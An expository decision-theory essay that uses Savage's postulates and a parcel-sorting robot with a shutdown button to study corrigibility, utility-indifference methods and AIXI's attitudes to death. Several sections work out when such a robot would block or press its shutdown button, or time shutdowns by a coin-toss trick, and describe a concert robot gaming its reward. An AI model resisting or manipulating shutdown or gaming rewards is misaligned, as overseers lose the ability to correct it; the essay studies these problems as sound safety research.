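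Some comparisons between incoherent acts are harmless for a different reason. One of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle, implies that when two acts yield the same outcome in some state, their ranking does not depend on what that outcome is. For example, "O30 if pressed, O20 if not" and "O30 if pressed, O18 if not" are both incoherent because they yield O30 if pressed. Replacing O30 with D10 in both turns the first into Steady and the second into a coherent act that is not on the menu. The ranking of these two coherent acts therefore determines the ranking of the incoherent pair.

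The constant acts for O30 and D14 have no such substitute. They differ in both columns, and each has its bad cell in a different column. Yet Savage's method uses this comparison to decide whether the robot would rather have two hours and thirty parcels or one hour and fourteen parcels. If an engineer fills in the answer by assuming that the robot values only parcels, the theorem returns that assumption. Gaifman and Liu observe that even the cook works out his ranking from how likely he thinks the states are and what he would gain from each consequence. A ranking calculated from utilities can't be independent evidence for those utilities.

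Asking the robot would not settle the matter either. Suppose an engineer asks a robot that can answer questions how it would rank running for two hours when a button press had shut it down after one. The robot might make sense of this by imagining a loose wire, a restart or a barricaded control room. If it dislikes defying the supervisor, it could rank O30 highly when it imagines the loose wire and very low when it imagines the barricade. The engineer might then conclude that the robot is eager to keep running or that it is happy to stop, depending on a detail that the question left out. The two could agree on the wording but understand it differently, like the parties to one of Schipper's contradictory contracts.

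The engineer can ask about the loose wire directly by using a model that includes a state for it. The answer would show how much the robot wants a second hour when the button fails, but it would not supply a ranking for O30 in the state where the button works.

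## Finding where Savage's proof uses the missing acts

Deleting the 27 incoherent functions from model A leaves nine acts, none of them constant. Savage's proof needs constant acts only at some steps, and we can use his seven postulates to identify the steps that still apply to the robot.

### The seven postulates

Here *f* ≽ *g* means that the agent considers *f* at least as good as *g*, *f* ≻ *g* means that it strictly prefers *f*, and c(*x*) is the constant act that yields *x*. Savage also compared acts *f* and *g* "given" an event *E* by changing both acts outside *E* so that they agree there, then checking which one the agent ranks higher. If the agent is indifferent between all acts given *E*, then *E* is null, which Savage took to mean that the agent considers *E* virtually impossible.

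The postulates below follow the list in Gaifman and Liu's later paper. Most of the names come from Abdellaoui and Wakker's *Savage for dummies and experts* (2020).

- P1 (ordering): the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. Either *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*, and if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*.
- P2 (sure-thing principle): where two acts agree, it makes no difference what they agree on. f|E + h|Ē ≽ g|E + h|Ē exactly when f|E + h′|Ē ≽ g|E + h′|Ē.
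- P3 (monotonicity): learning that a non-null event has occurred does not change the ranking of consequences. c(x) ≽ c(y) given E exactly when c(x) ≽ c(y).
- P4 (independence of beliefs from tastes): the prizes do not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. If c(x) ≻ c(y) and c(x′) ≻ c(y′), then c(x)|E + c(y)|Ē ≽ c(x)|F + c(y)|F̄ exactly when c(x′)|E + c(y′)|Ē ≽ c(x′)|F + c(y′)|F̄.
- P5 (non-triviality): the agent prefers some consequence to another. c(x) ≻ c(y) for some x and y.
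- P6 (event continuity): no consequence is so good or so bad that it still matters on a sufficiently improbable event. If f ≻ g, then for any x the states divide into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that, for each i, c(x)|Eᵢ + f|Ēᵢ ≻ g and f ≻ c(x)|Eᵢ + g|Ēᵢ.
- P7 (infinitely many consequences): an act that is at least as good as everything another act might yield is at least as good as that act. If f ≽ c(g(s)) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E.

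P1 and P2 do not mention constant acts. P3, P4 and P5 depend on how the agent ranks constant acts. P6 and P7 also mention constant acts, but they need only an act that yields *x* throughout some event and something else outside it.

Savage introduced P2 and P3 with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that each postulate is equivalent to a rule for this kind of case-by-case reasoning. For P2, the rule is that *f* is at least as good as *g* if it is at least as good given each event in a partition (a division of the states into non-overlapping events). For P3, the rule is that *f* is at least as good as *g* if, on each event in a partition, *f* yields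 a consequence at least as good as the one *g* yields. If the consequence of *f* is also strictly better on some non-null event in the partition, then *f* is strictly better than *g*.

The robot can still use the rule for P2. Suppose it prefers *f* to *g* given "pressed" and also given "not pressed". Replacing *f*'s entry for "pressed" with *g*'s makes the act worse, and replacing the other entry makes it worse again and turns it into *g*, so the robot prefers *f* to *g*. The intermediate act is coherent if *f* and *g* are. The rule for P3, however, first needs a ranking of consequences, which Savage obtained from constant acts.

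Removing P3 from the list wouldn't eliminate the reliance on constant acts, because P4 and P5 also use them. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that the other postulates imply P3. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the paper's wording of P5 and P6 and pointed out that the proof needs neither. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that P3 is the only redundant postulate, so P4 and P5 can't be dropped in the same way.

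### Betting on the button

The proof begins by deriving "more probable than" from bets, in the same way that Savage's man with two eggs reveals which one he trusts. Take two consequences, *x* and *y*, with c(*x*) ≻ c(*y*). A bet on *E* yields *x* if *E* occurs and *y* if it doesn't. The agent considers *E* at least as probable as *F* if it likes a bet on *E* at least as much as a bet on *F* with the same stakes:

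c(x)|E + c(y)|Ē ≽ c(x)|F + c(y)|F̄.

As Gaifman and Liu point out, this stage requires only two constant acts, provided the agent is not indifferent between them. P5 guarantees that such a pair exists, and P4 ensures that any other such pair would give the same result.

The resulting relation behaves as a comparison of probabilities should. It ranks all events, makes none less probable than the impossible event, and makes the certain event more probable than the impossible one. Also, if *C* overlaps with neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* is at least as probable as *B* exactly when "*A* or *C*" is at least as probable as "*B* or *C*". This last property follows from P2, because bets on "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" both yield *x* on *C*, and replacing that *x* with *y* in both leaves bets on *A* and *B*.

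To find out whether the robot considers a press more probable than no press, we would check whether it prefers a bet on "pressed" to a bet on "not pressed". The first bet yields the prize *x* if the supervisor presses the button, and the second yields *x* if she doesn't, so each prize would have to be possible in both states. In model A no consequence is possible in both states.

| x | y | Bet on "pressed" | Bet on "not pressed" |
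|---|---|---|---|
| D14 | O18 | coherent (Front-load) | both cells bad |
| O30 | D4 | both cells bad | coherent (Late start) |
| D14 | D4 | bad cell if not pressed | bad cell if not pressed |
| O30 | O18 | bad cell if pressed | bad cell if pressed |

Every other choice of stakes follows one of these four patterns. There are 30 ways to choose *x* and a different *y* from the six consequences. In 18 of them exactly one of the two bets is coherent, and in the other 12 neither is, so the comparison always includes at least one act that describes something impossible.

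The robot's choice between Front-load and Late start can't be read as a simple bet on whether the button is pressed, because the stakes differ between the columns. Front-load does better under "pressed", with D14 rather than D4, and Late start does better under "not pressed", with O30 rather than O18. If the robot chooses Late start, it may think a press unlikely, or it may care more about the step from O18 to O30 than about the step from D4 to D14. Savage's man would win the same dollar with either egg, so a difference in stakes can't explain his choice.

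We can't avoid the missing constant acts by using prizes that are equally good instead of identical, because we would need those acts to tell which prizes are equally good. If D14 were exactly as good as O18, for example, one could stand in for the other across the boundary, but in Savage's theory "exactly as good" means that the agent is indifferent between c(D14) and c(O18).

The robot can still compare events within "pressed" if the states are more detailed. Suppose the foreman spins a wheel every morning that is partly red and partly blue, and the wheel doesn't affect the sorting or the supervisor. A state now specifies both where the pointer stops and whether the supervisor presses the button.

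| Act | Pressed, red | Pressed, blue | Not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | D14 | D4 | O20 |
| Bet on blue | D4 | D14 | O20 |

Both acts are coherent, and the foreman could offer them as contracts if he knew in advance what the supervisor would do. He would start the robot on Steady if she wasn't going to press the button, and otherwise on Front-load or Late start, depending on the colour. If the robot prefers D14 to D4 given a press and would rather bet on red, it considers "pressed and red" more probable than "pressed and blue". By P2, its preference between the acts would be the same if O30 replaced O20 in both rows. We can also require, as a local version of P4, that this preference stay the same if D10 replaces D4.

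Within "not pressed", O30 and O18 can serve as stakes in the same way. But no coherent pair of bets with the same stakes can compare "pressed and red" with "not pressed and red", because the agent is shut down in one event and not in the other.

### Turning comparisons into numbers

Some orderings of events obey all the rules above but don't correspond to any numerical probabilities. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published a counterexample with only five states. Savage used P6 to rule out such cases. It implies that if *E* is more probable than *F*, the states can be divided so finely that *E* is still more probable than *F* after any one piece is added to *F*.

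Suppose the states divide into 1,000 equally probable pieces. If *E* is at least as probable as 250 of them together but less probable than 251, its probability is at least 0.250 and less than 0.251. More pieces give a narrower range, and in the limit only one number is left.

Savage had only comparisons between events, so he could not assume equal pieces. He instead used what he called almost uniform partitions, in which any *r* + 1 pieces together are at least as probable as any *r*. To construct them, he divided an event into two parts and a small remainder, such that either part together with the remainder is at least as probable as the other part. He then repeatedly moved some of the remainder into the two parts, each time moving a portion at least as probable as what was left. The remainder therefore at least halved each time and eventually became less probable than any given non-null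 event. He proved that if almost uniform partitions exist for every number of pieces, at most one probability function can agree with the ordering. P6 guarantees that such a function exists.

The original model A, without the wheel, fails P6 in its usual form because it has only two states and neither can be divided. This problem is separate from shutdown. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions, which some finite models satisfy, including one with *n* equally probable states and two consequences. Their theorem retains P4 and P5, so it doesn't cover the robot either.

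If the wheel can stop at any point on its rim, we can divide each side of the boundary as finely as we like. Savage's method can then assign probabilities within "pressed", such as 1/2 for red given a press, and likewise within "not pressed", as long as the robot's preferences satisfy the local versions of the postulates. The method still can't assign a probability to the press itself, because we would have to find out how many small pieces of "not pressed" are together as probable as "pressed", and each comparison would again be a bet across the boundary.

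### Assigning utilities

Once he had probabilities, Savage could measure utilities as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done in the 1940s for lotteries with known probabilities. Choose a good consequence *b* and a bad one *w*, and set *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0. For any consequence *x* between them, find an event *E* such that the agent is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and betting on *E* with *b* and *w* as stakes:

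c(x) ~ c(b)|E + c(w)|Ē, and then u(x) = P(E).

In the earlier holiday example, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 because the traveller is indifferent between going there for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A suitable *E* exists because the states are divided finely enough. As *E* becomes more probable, the bet improves from as bad as *w* to as good as *b*, and somewhere in between it is exactly as good as *x*.

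This method also explains why the agent maximises an average. Let *f* yield xᵢ on the event Eᵢ. Within each Eᵢ, replace xᵢ with the equivalent gamble, which gives *b* on a fraction *u*(xᵢ) of that event and *w* on the rest. The new act is exactly as good as *f* and yields only *b* or *w*. Its chance of yielding *b* is

P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of *f*. Of two acts that yield only *b* or *w*, the agent prefers the one that is more likely to yield *b*, so it ranks all such acts by expected utility.

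At this stage Savage needs a constant act for every consequence, because he defines *u*(*x*) by comparing c(*x*) with a gamble. The robot has no constant act for any of the six consequences, and the gamble is usually missing too. For example, to place O18 on a scale where D4 is 0 and O30 is 1, we would have to adjust *E* in the gamble "O30 on *E*, D4 otherwise" until the robot was indifferent between that gamble and c(O18). But we can't adjust *E*, because the gamble is coherent only if *E* is exactly the event "not pressed", in which case the gamble is Late start.

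We can measure utilities within one side. Suppose that, for a given running time, the robot values each parcel equally, and set the utility of D4 to 0 and of D14 to 1. The robot is then indifferent between D10 throughout "pressed" and a gamble there that gives D14 with probability 0.6 and D4 with probability 0.4, as long as both options give the same O consequence without a press. D10 therefore has a utility of 0.6. On a separate scale for "not pressed", with O18 at 0 and O30 at 1, O20 has a utility of 1/6.

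These numbers don't show whether the robot prefers D10 to O20, because each scale has its own zero and unit. When the robot chooses between Late start and Front-load, it compares a gap on one scale with a gap on the other, but only after multiplying each gap by the unknown probability of its side.

Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, says that Savage's strategy of proof is feasible only if the agent's options include every act with finitely many consequences. His own theorem takes the utilities of acts and consequences as given and shows when each act's utility equals the expected utility of its consequences. It works with a much smaller set of acts, but still assumes that the set contains two constant acts, one better than the other. Gaifman and Liu likewise need just two constant acts to derive utilities for acts with finitely many consequences, but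 model A has none.

### Shutdown at any moment

The steps so far cover acts with finitely many consequences, and P7 extends the result to the rest. Savage considered the objection that nobody needs the extension. In the passage Gaifman and Liu quote, he notes that even a human life has only finitely many possible lengths if we round to the nearest microsecond and ignore lives longer than a thousand years. He rejected the objection because the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that a theory of choice has a different purpose, and that acts with finitely many consequences are enough for it.

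The parcel robot example has only six consequences, so it doesn't require P7. It might require P7 if the supervisor could press the button at any moment during the two hours and the modeller treated time as continuous, because "keep an even pace until stopped" would then be an act with infinitely many consequences, one for each running time.

To apply P7 to this act on an event *E*, we would take its consequence in one state and suppose that the robot gets it throughout *E*. If *E* includes two different stopping times, the robot would have to run for the same length of time in both, which is incoherent. If *E* includes only one stopping time, the consequences differ only in how many parcels the robot sorts. It can sort only finitely many in that time, so there are finitely many consequences and P7 adds nothing. Continuous running time would therefore make P7 necessary only when *E* includes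 more than one stopping time, and in those cases we can't apply it.

### Which postulates still say something

In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern restate P1 to P6 for any set of acts with finitely many consequences by adding conditions such as "if these acts are in the set". The middle column below applies their versions to the nine coherent acts of the original model A. The last column gives the local versions that we can still require within each side once the states include the wheel.

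| Postulate | On the nine coherent acts | Within "pressed" or "not pressed" |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | can be stated in full | can be stated in full |
| P2 | can be stated in full | can be stated in full |
| P3 | true whatever the robot prefers | the pointer's position does not change the ranking of D consequences, or of O consequences |
| P4 | true whatever the robot prefers | the choice of stakes does not affect bets within one side |
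| P5 | false whatever the robot prefers | the robot prefers one D consequence to another, and one O consequence to another |
| P6 | true whatever the robot prefers | each side can be divided into pieces too improbable to reverse a given preference |
| P7 | not needed | not needed |

P3 and P4 are true on the nine acts only because they begin "if these constant acts are in the set", and none is. P6 is trivially true for a similar reason. It requires only that some division of the states works, and we can choose the one that puts all the states in a single piece. Substituting *x* on that piece gives a constant act, which isn't in the set, so there is nothing to check. Even a robot with wildly erratic preferences would satisfy these versions of P3, P4 and P6, so an engineer would learn nothing about a robot by testing it against them.

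P5 fails because it requires two constant acts. We could instead keep all 36 functions as acts and let the robot leave the incoherent ones unranked, but then P1 would fail, because it requires the robot to compare every pair. Savage considered allowing some acts to be incomparable. He guessed that this would be a blind alley, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

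Savage's theorem therefore does not apply to the robot in model A, but this is not evidence that the robot is irrational. Savage wanted to use the postulates to check his own decisions for inconsistency. If he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt uncomfortable and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. The robot can't satisfy P5 by reversing a preference, because P5 is false however it ranks the nine acts. Savage included P5 to exclude a person who doesn't care what happens to him, but the robot can care a great deal about whether it follows Late start or Front-load.

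The theorem wouldn't apply to the robot in model A even if the robot maximised expected utility, for example because its designer had programmed in its utilities and a probability of 1/2 for a press. An observer who saw only the robot's ranking of the nine coherent acts could not use the theorem to recover that probability.

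## What the surviving preferences reveal about belief and resistance

P1 (ordering) and P2 (the sure-thing principle) still apply in full to the nine coherent acts of model A. With some technical conditions, they support a weaker representation theorem, which gives every coherent act a score. The scores predict which work plan the robot will choose, but they don't show how likely it thinks a press is, and they often don't show whether it would resist one.

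### One value function for each state

A coherent act in model A combines any D consequence with any O consequence, much as a shopping basket combines any amount of bread with any amount of wine. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, we can represent preferences over such combinations by giving each component its own value and adding the values up. For the robot, this means

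V(f) = v_P(f(pressed)) + v_N(f(not pressed)),

where the robot weakly prefers *f* to *g* exactly when V(*f*) is at least as high as V(*g*). The function v_P gives a number only to D consequences, and v_N only to O consequences, so neither has to value something that its state rules out.

*Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences* (Maggis and Maran, 2020) states Debreu's theorem for a finite number of states and acts that pay amounts of money. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive, obey the sure-thing principle, and be continuous, so that a small enough change in the payments never reverses a strict preference. At least three states must be non-null, meaning that what an act pays in them can affect the agent's preferences, and the agent must prefer more money to less in every non-null state.

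In that version every amount of money is possible in every state, but the robot's consequences aren't all possible in every state. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026), an economics paper that uses the result as a tool, restates a version that Wakker proved in 1989. In Wakker's version each state can have its own set of consequences, as long as the set has no gaps. The robot still doesn't meet the conditions, because it has only two states and its consequences are counted in whole parcels, which leaves gaps.

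With two states, the sure-thing principle is too weak. Write (D10, O18) for the act that gives D10 if the supervisor presses the button and O18 if she doesn't. Suppose the robot prefers (D10, O18) to (D4, O20), and also prefers (D14, O20) to (D10, O30). If an additive score exists, then

v_P(D10) + v_N(O18) > v_P(D4) + v_N(O20),

v_P(D14) + v_N(O20) > v_P(D10) + v_N(O30).

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v_P(D14) + v_N(O18) > v_P(D4) + v_N(O30), so an additive score requires the robot to prefer Front-load to Late start. With two states, P2 requires only that the robot rank the D consequences in the same order whatever it would get without a press, and rank the O consequences in the same order whatever it would get with one. A robot could satisfy P2 and still prefer Late start, but then no additive score would fit its preferences.

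If we replace each preference in this example with indifference, we get a requirement known as the Thomsen condition. Gonzales gives an example to show that it doesn't follow from the sure-thing principle when only two components are finely graded. Wakker needed only a weaker requirement, the hexagon condition. Suppose, with some extra parcel counts, that the robot has these indifferences:

- (D6, O18) ~ (D4, O20)
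- (D8, O18) ~ (D6, O20) ~ (D4, O22)

The steps from D4 to D6, D6 to D8, O18 to O20 and O20 to O22 must then all be worth the same. The hexagon condition therefore requires the robot to be indifferent between (D8, O20) and (D6, O22). When three states matter, the condition follows from the sure-thing principle. The foreman's red and blue wheel would supply the extra states.

Whole parcels cause a different problem because a finite number of comparisons leaves too much freedom in the scores. *An introduction to conjoint measurement* illustrates this with five rods that an experimenter can lay end to end only in certain pairs. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit everything the experimenter observes, but so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The second and third rods together are exactly as long as the first and fourth under the first set of lengths, but longer under the second. The experimenter can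 solve this by making many copies of one short rod and measuring everything against them.

Trade-offs serve the same purpose for preferences. If gaining two parcels when there is no press exactly makes up for losing two when there is one, the two steps are the same size, and an observer can use one to mark off equal steps in the other case. This works only if the steps can be small, for instance if the robot cares about kilograms sorted instead of whole parcels. Suppose the observer has made all the necessary comparisons and knows the scores as precisely as the theorem allows.

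Some freedom remains even then. If v_P and v_N represent the robot's preferences, so do

σ·v_P + τ_P and σ·v_N + τ_N

for any positive σ and any two constants τ_P and τ_N, and no other pair does. The algebraic theory that Krantz and his co-authors published in 1971 has the same uniqueness result, which *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) uses to join several scales into one. The scale σ is common to both sides because the observer can compare a step on one side with a step on the other. The constants are separate because every coherent act has exactly one D consequence and one O consequence. Adding 10 to the value of every D consequence adds 10 to the score of every act, so it changes no comparison.

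### Two beliefs with the same scores

If the robot maximises expected utility and thinks a press has probability *p*, then

v_P(Dn) = p × u(Dn) and v_N(On) = (1 − p) × u(On).

The theorem determines these products up to scale and constants, but it doesn't separate probabilities from utilities. A robot that gives a press a probability of 0.5 and values every parcel at 1 has the same products as a robot that gives a press a probability of 0.9 and values a parcel at 5/9 if the robot is shut down and at 5 if it isn't.

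| Act | The 0.5 robot | The 0.9 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 | 0.9 × 50/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 |
| Front-load | 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 18 = 16 | 0.9 × 70/9 + 0.1 × 90 = 16 |
| Late start | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 30 = 17 | 0.9 × 20/9 + 0.1 × 150 = 17 |

The other six coherent acts also each score the same for both robots, because a parcel adds half a point in either column. When the observer knew only how the robot ranked its three work plans, more rankings might have settled the matter. Here the observer knows the exact score of every coherent act and still can't tell the robots apart.

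Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general rule. If we replace a belief with any other that gives every state a positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, the expected utility of every act stays the same. In the robot's case, the factors are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a similar pair exists for every probability between 0 and 1.

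Economists usually remove this freedom by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Tsakas shows how badly this assumption can mislead, using the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so she will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering.

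The assumption has no effect for the robot, so it isn't wrong in this way. No consequence in model A occurs in both states, so any utilities satisfy the rule that a consequence must have the same utility wherever it occurs. To rule out the 0.9 robot, the analyst would have to assume that a parcel is worth the same whether or not the robot is shut down, and nothing in the robot's preferences over coherent acts supports that assumption.

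Tsakas rejects an early view among theorists that none of this matters because all the representations predict the same choices. He replies that people often want to know a belief for purposes other than predicting choices. The husband's employer, for example, might want to use the wife's estimate to decide whether to extend his contract.

The two robots also make different choices if their beliefs change. Suppose the supervisor announces an 80% chance that she will press the button, and both robots believe her. The 0.5 robot now expects 14.8 from Front-load and 9.2 from Late start, so it switches to Front-load. The 0.9 robot, which had thought a press was more likely than 80%, now expects about 24.2 from Front-load and 31.8 from Late start, so it stays with Late start.

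Rewarding the robots for accurate forecasts wouldn't expose the difference either. A common method gives a fixed reward minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecasting error. Tsakas shows that an agent then reports its real odds multiplied by the relative worth of the reward in the two states. The 0.9 robot has real odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a press, but a parcel is worth only one ninth as much to it after a press. If the reward is in parcels, it therefore reports even odds, just like the 0.5 robot.

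### Disbelief and indifference

Some AI researchers have used this ambiguity as a design tool. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a way to make an agent behave as if some event *Z* could never happen, without changing its beliefs. The earliest work on indifference methods that they cite is Armstrong's own report from 2010, *Utility Indifference*. The designer pays the agent a fixed reward *c* whenever *Z* happens and its usual reward *R* otherwise. Its expected reward is then

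P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected R if Z does not happen).

If the agent can't influence *Z*, its actions don't change the first term or the factor 1 − P(*Z*). It can therefore only try to maximise its expected reward given that *Z* does not happen, just as an agent certain that *Z* won't happen would. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin. Someone who is sure that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone whose reward is fixed if it lands heads, because the bet can't affect them in that case.

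In another of their examples, a robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to visitors it judges old enough to drink, and later serves alcohol to anyone wearing one. A human checks only 1% of visitors. If the robot's reward counts only when a human checks, the robot acts as if someone were always checking, and gives wristbands and alcohol only to visitors it believes are old enough.

The same change to the parcel robot would give D4, D10 and D14 equal utility. The robot would then choose Late start no matter how likely it thought a press was, and so would a robot certain there would be no press. "Pressed" is a null event for both, so an observer who sees only the preferences can't tell whether the robot doesn't expect the press or doesn't care what happens after it.

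This method works only if the agent can't influence the event. If it can, P(*Z*) depends on what the agent does, and the size of *c* matters. The concert robot, for example, can influence who has a wristband. When its designers reward it for serving people who have one, it gives one to everybody at the door so that it can serve more drinks later.

### The constant that decides resistance

Adding a constant *c* to the utility of every D consequence doesn't change how the 0.5 robot ranks the nine coherent acts. Each of these acts contains one D consequence, which has a probability of 0.5, so every score rises by *c*/2. This *c* is the free constant τ_P from the uniqueness result. The ranking is therefore the same whether the robot would much rather be shut down than keep running (very high *c*) or dreads being shut down (very low *c*).

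In model B, the robot can interfere with the button. The probability that the supervisor wants to press it is still 0.5. Block reduces the chance of a press to 0 and Press raises it to 1, and the robot loses *k* parcels by choosing either one.

| Option | Best plan to combine it with | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Late start | 17 + c/2 |
| Block | Late start | 30 − k |
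| Press | Front-load | 14 + c − k |

Leaving the button alone is at least as good as Block if *c* ≥ 26 − 2*k*, and at least as good as Press if *c* ≤ 6 + 2*k*. It is therefore best only if

26 − 2k ≤ c ≤ 6 + 2k.

When interfering with the button loses the robot 6 parcels, the robot will leave the button alone only if *c* is between 14 and 18. A robot with *c* = 0 would block the button, one with *c* = 16 would leave it alone, and one with *c* = 30 would press it. An engineer who tested only their preferences among coherent acts would find no difference between the three robots.

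When interference loses the robot 5 parcels, only *c* = 16 works, and it gives all three options an expected utility of 25. When interference loses it 1 parcel, as in the original model B, *c* would have to be at least 24 and at most 8, so no constant works. The robot blocks the button if *c* is below 16 and presses it if *c* is above 16.

The robot has a reason to interfere with the button even though *c* = 16 makes the best shutdown consequence, D14, exactly as good as the best running consequence, O30. It would get 29 from either kind of interference and only 25 from leaving the button alone. Without interference, it has to choose a plan before it knows whether it will be stopped, and Late start leaves it with just four parcels if it is. Interfering lets it know in advance, so it can safely choose Late start if there will be no press and Front-load if there will be one.

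A coin toss shows why no constant can remove this incentive. Suppose the robot blocks the button and follows Late start if a fair coin lands heads, and presses the button and follows Front-load if it lands tails. It is shut down half the time, so *c* contributes *c*/2, as it does when the robot leaves the button alone. But its average number of parcels rises from 17 to 22 − *k*. If *k* is below 5, the coin toss is therefore better than leaving the button alone for every value of *c*. At least one of Block and Press must be at least as good as the coin toss, because the coin toss's value is the average of theirs.

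An observer can therefore learn something about resistance from the robot's preferences over coherent acts. Suppose the observer learns that the robot prefers (D13, O29) to all three of its work plans. Whatever *p* and *c* are, the score of (D13, O29) is an average of the expected utilities of Press and Block when each means giving up one parcel, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. At least one of them must then have a higher expected utility than leaving the button alone. So if the robot maximises expected utility, and keeps the same beliefs and utilities when it gains the power to interfere, it will interfere when this means giving up only one parcel. But the observer can't tell whether it will block the button or press it.

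The number of parcels the robot would give up to block the button also depends on its belief, which the scores do not determine. With no constant added, the 0.5 robot would give up as many as 12 and the 0.9 robot as many as 26. The 0.9 robot is more confident that the supervisor wants to press the button, and it values parcels more highly when it keeps running.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post about agents with incomplete preferences (agents that don't rank every pair of outcomes), describes a manoeuvre like the coin toss. Such an agent might cause a press in some cases and prevent one in others, keeping the overall chance of a press the same while getting better outcomes when the button isn't pressed. In the discussion below the post, a reader asks why this would be bad if the chance doesn't change. The answer is that the button is meant to let people choose when to use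 it, and a robot that tosses a coin shuts down as often as the supervisor would have wanted but at the wrong times.

The post also argues that an agent with complete preferences can't always refuse to give something up to cause or prevent a press while still caring about how well it does in each case. We can check this by supposing that the parcel robot can interfere at the last minute, after it has followed a plan for an hour and seen whether the supervisor is about to press the button. If stopped then, it would lose 26 parcels under Late start, 10 under Steady and 4 under Front-load. It refuses to interfere in either direction only if *c* is within *k* of that number. To work for all three plans, a single constant has to be within *k* of both 26 and 4, which is possible only if interfering means giving up at least 11 parcels.

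### Corrections that depend on the plan

A designer could instead use a different constant for each plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose something like this for an agent that switches from one reward to another. At the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to what it could have expected under the old reward minus what it now expects under the new one. If we treat shutdown as such a switch, the parcel robot would receive 26 if it was stopped under Late start, 10 under Steady and 4 under Front-load. Late start would then be worth 30 whether or not the supervisor pressed the button, so the robot would leave the button alone if interfering with it lost any parcels at all.

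These corrections, unlike a single constant, change the robot's preferences over coherent acts. D4 now has a utility of 30, D10 has 20 and D14 has 18, so the robot would rather have sorted four parcels than fourteen when it is stopped. It chooses Late start even if a press is almost certain. This agrees with Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem that, before the switch, such an agent does whatever is best under the old reward alone. The robot no longer resists shutdown, but it doesn't prepare for it either. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it.

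### Shifting rewards in universal AI

The constant also appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises reward and can learn any computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting forever. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

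Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but here it can, because the reward for death stays at 0. Suppose an agent can either die at once or live on with a reward of 0.5 at every step. It chooses to live. If a programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, living gives −0.5 at every step and death still gives 0, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment, avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are all negative.

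Lowering every reward for staying alive has the same effect as raising the value of death, so the programmer's choice of reward range acts like *c*. As with the parcel robot, this choice has no effect if the agent can't influence how long it survives, because the shift changes the value of every course of action by the same amount. The programmer can set this constant, but someone who only observes the parcel robot has to infer it. Martin and colleagues point out that a programmer can also add an explicit death state and choose its reward directly.

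"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could grow more dangerous. The paper acknowledges that an agent that seeks its own death would be a safety risk too. It also cautions that AIXI and its relatives are incomputable, and that real agents may behave differently.

Another of their results shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action it actually takes, tends to zero as it survives, even if the true chance does not. We therefore can't find out what an agent believes by assuming that experience has taught it the true probability of shutdown. Each step AIXI survives is evidence that its environment is safe, and it can't learn from its own death, the only event that would be evidence of danger. The parcel robot could avoid this mistake if someone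 restarted it every morning and its log recorded the days on which the supervisor had stopped it.

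## Restoring the missing acts with outcomes that survive shutdown

A modeller can add constant acts to model A by leaving the running time out of the consequences, or by finding a few outcomes that could occur whether or not the supervisor presses the button.

### Counting only parcels

If the consequences are just numbers of parcels, the robot's table becomes:

| Act | Button pressed | Button not pressed |
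|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 20 |
| Front-load | 14 | 18 |
| Late start | 4 | 30 |

All 36 functions are now coherent, including the six constant acts. This robot can't sort thirty parcels in an hour, but a faster one could. Some of the constant acts are easy to add to the menu. For example, the robot can end up with fourteen parcels in either state by following Front-load and standing idle if it gets a second hour.

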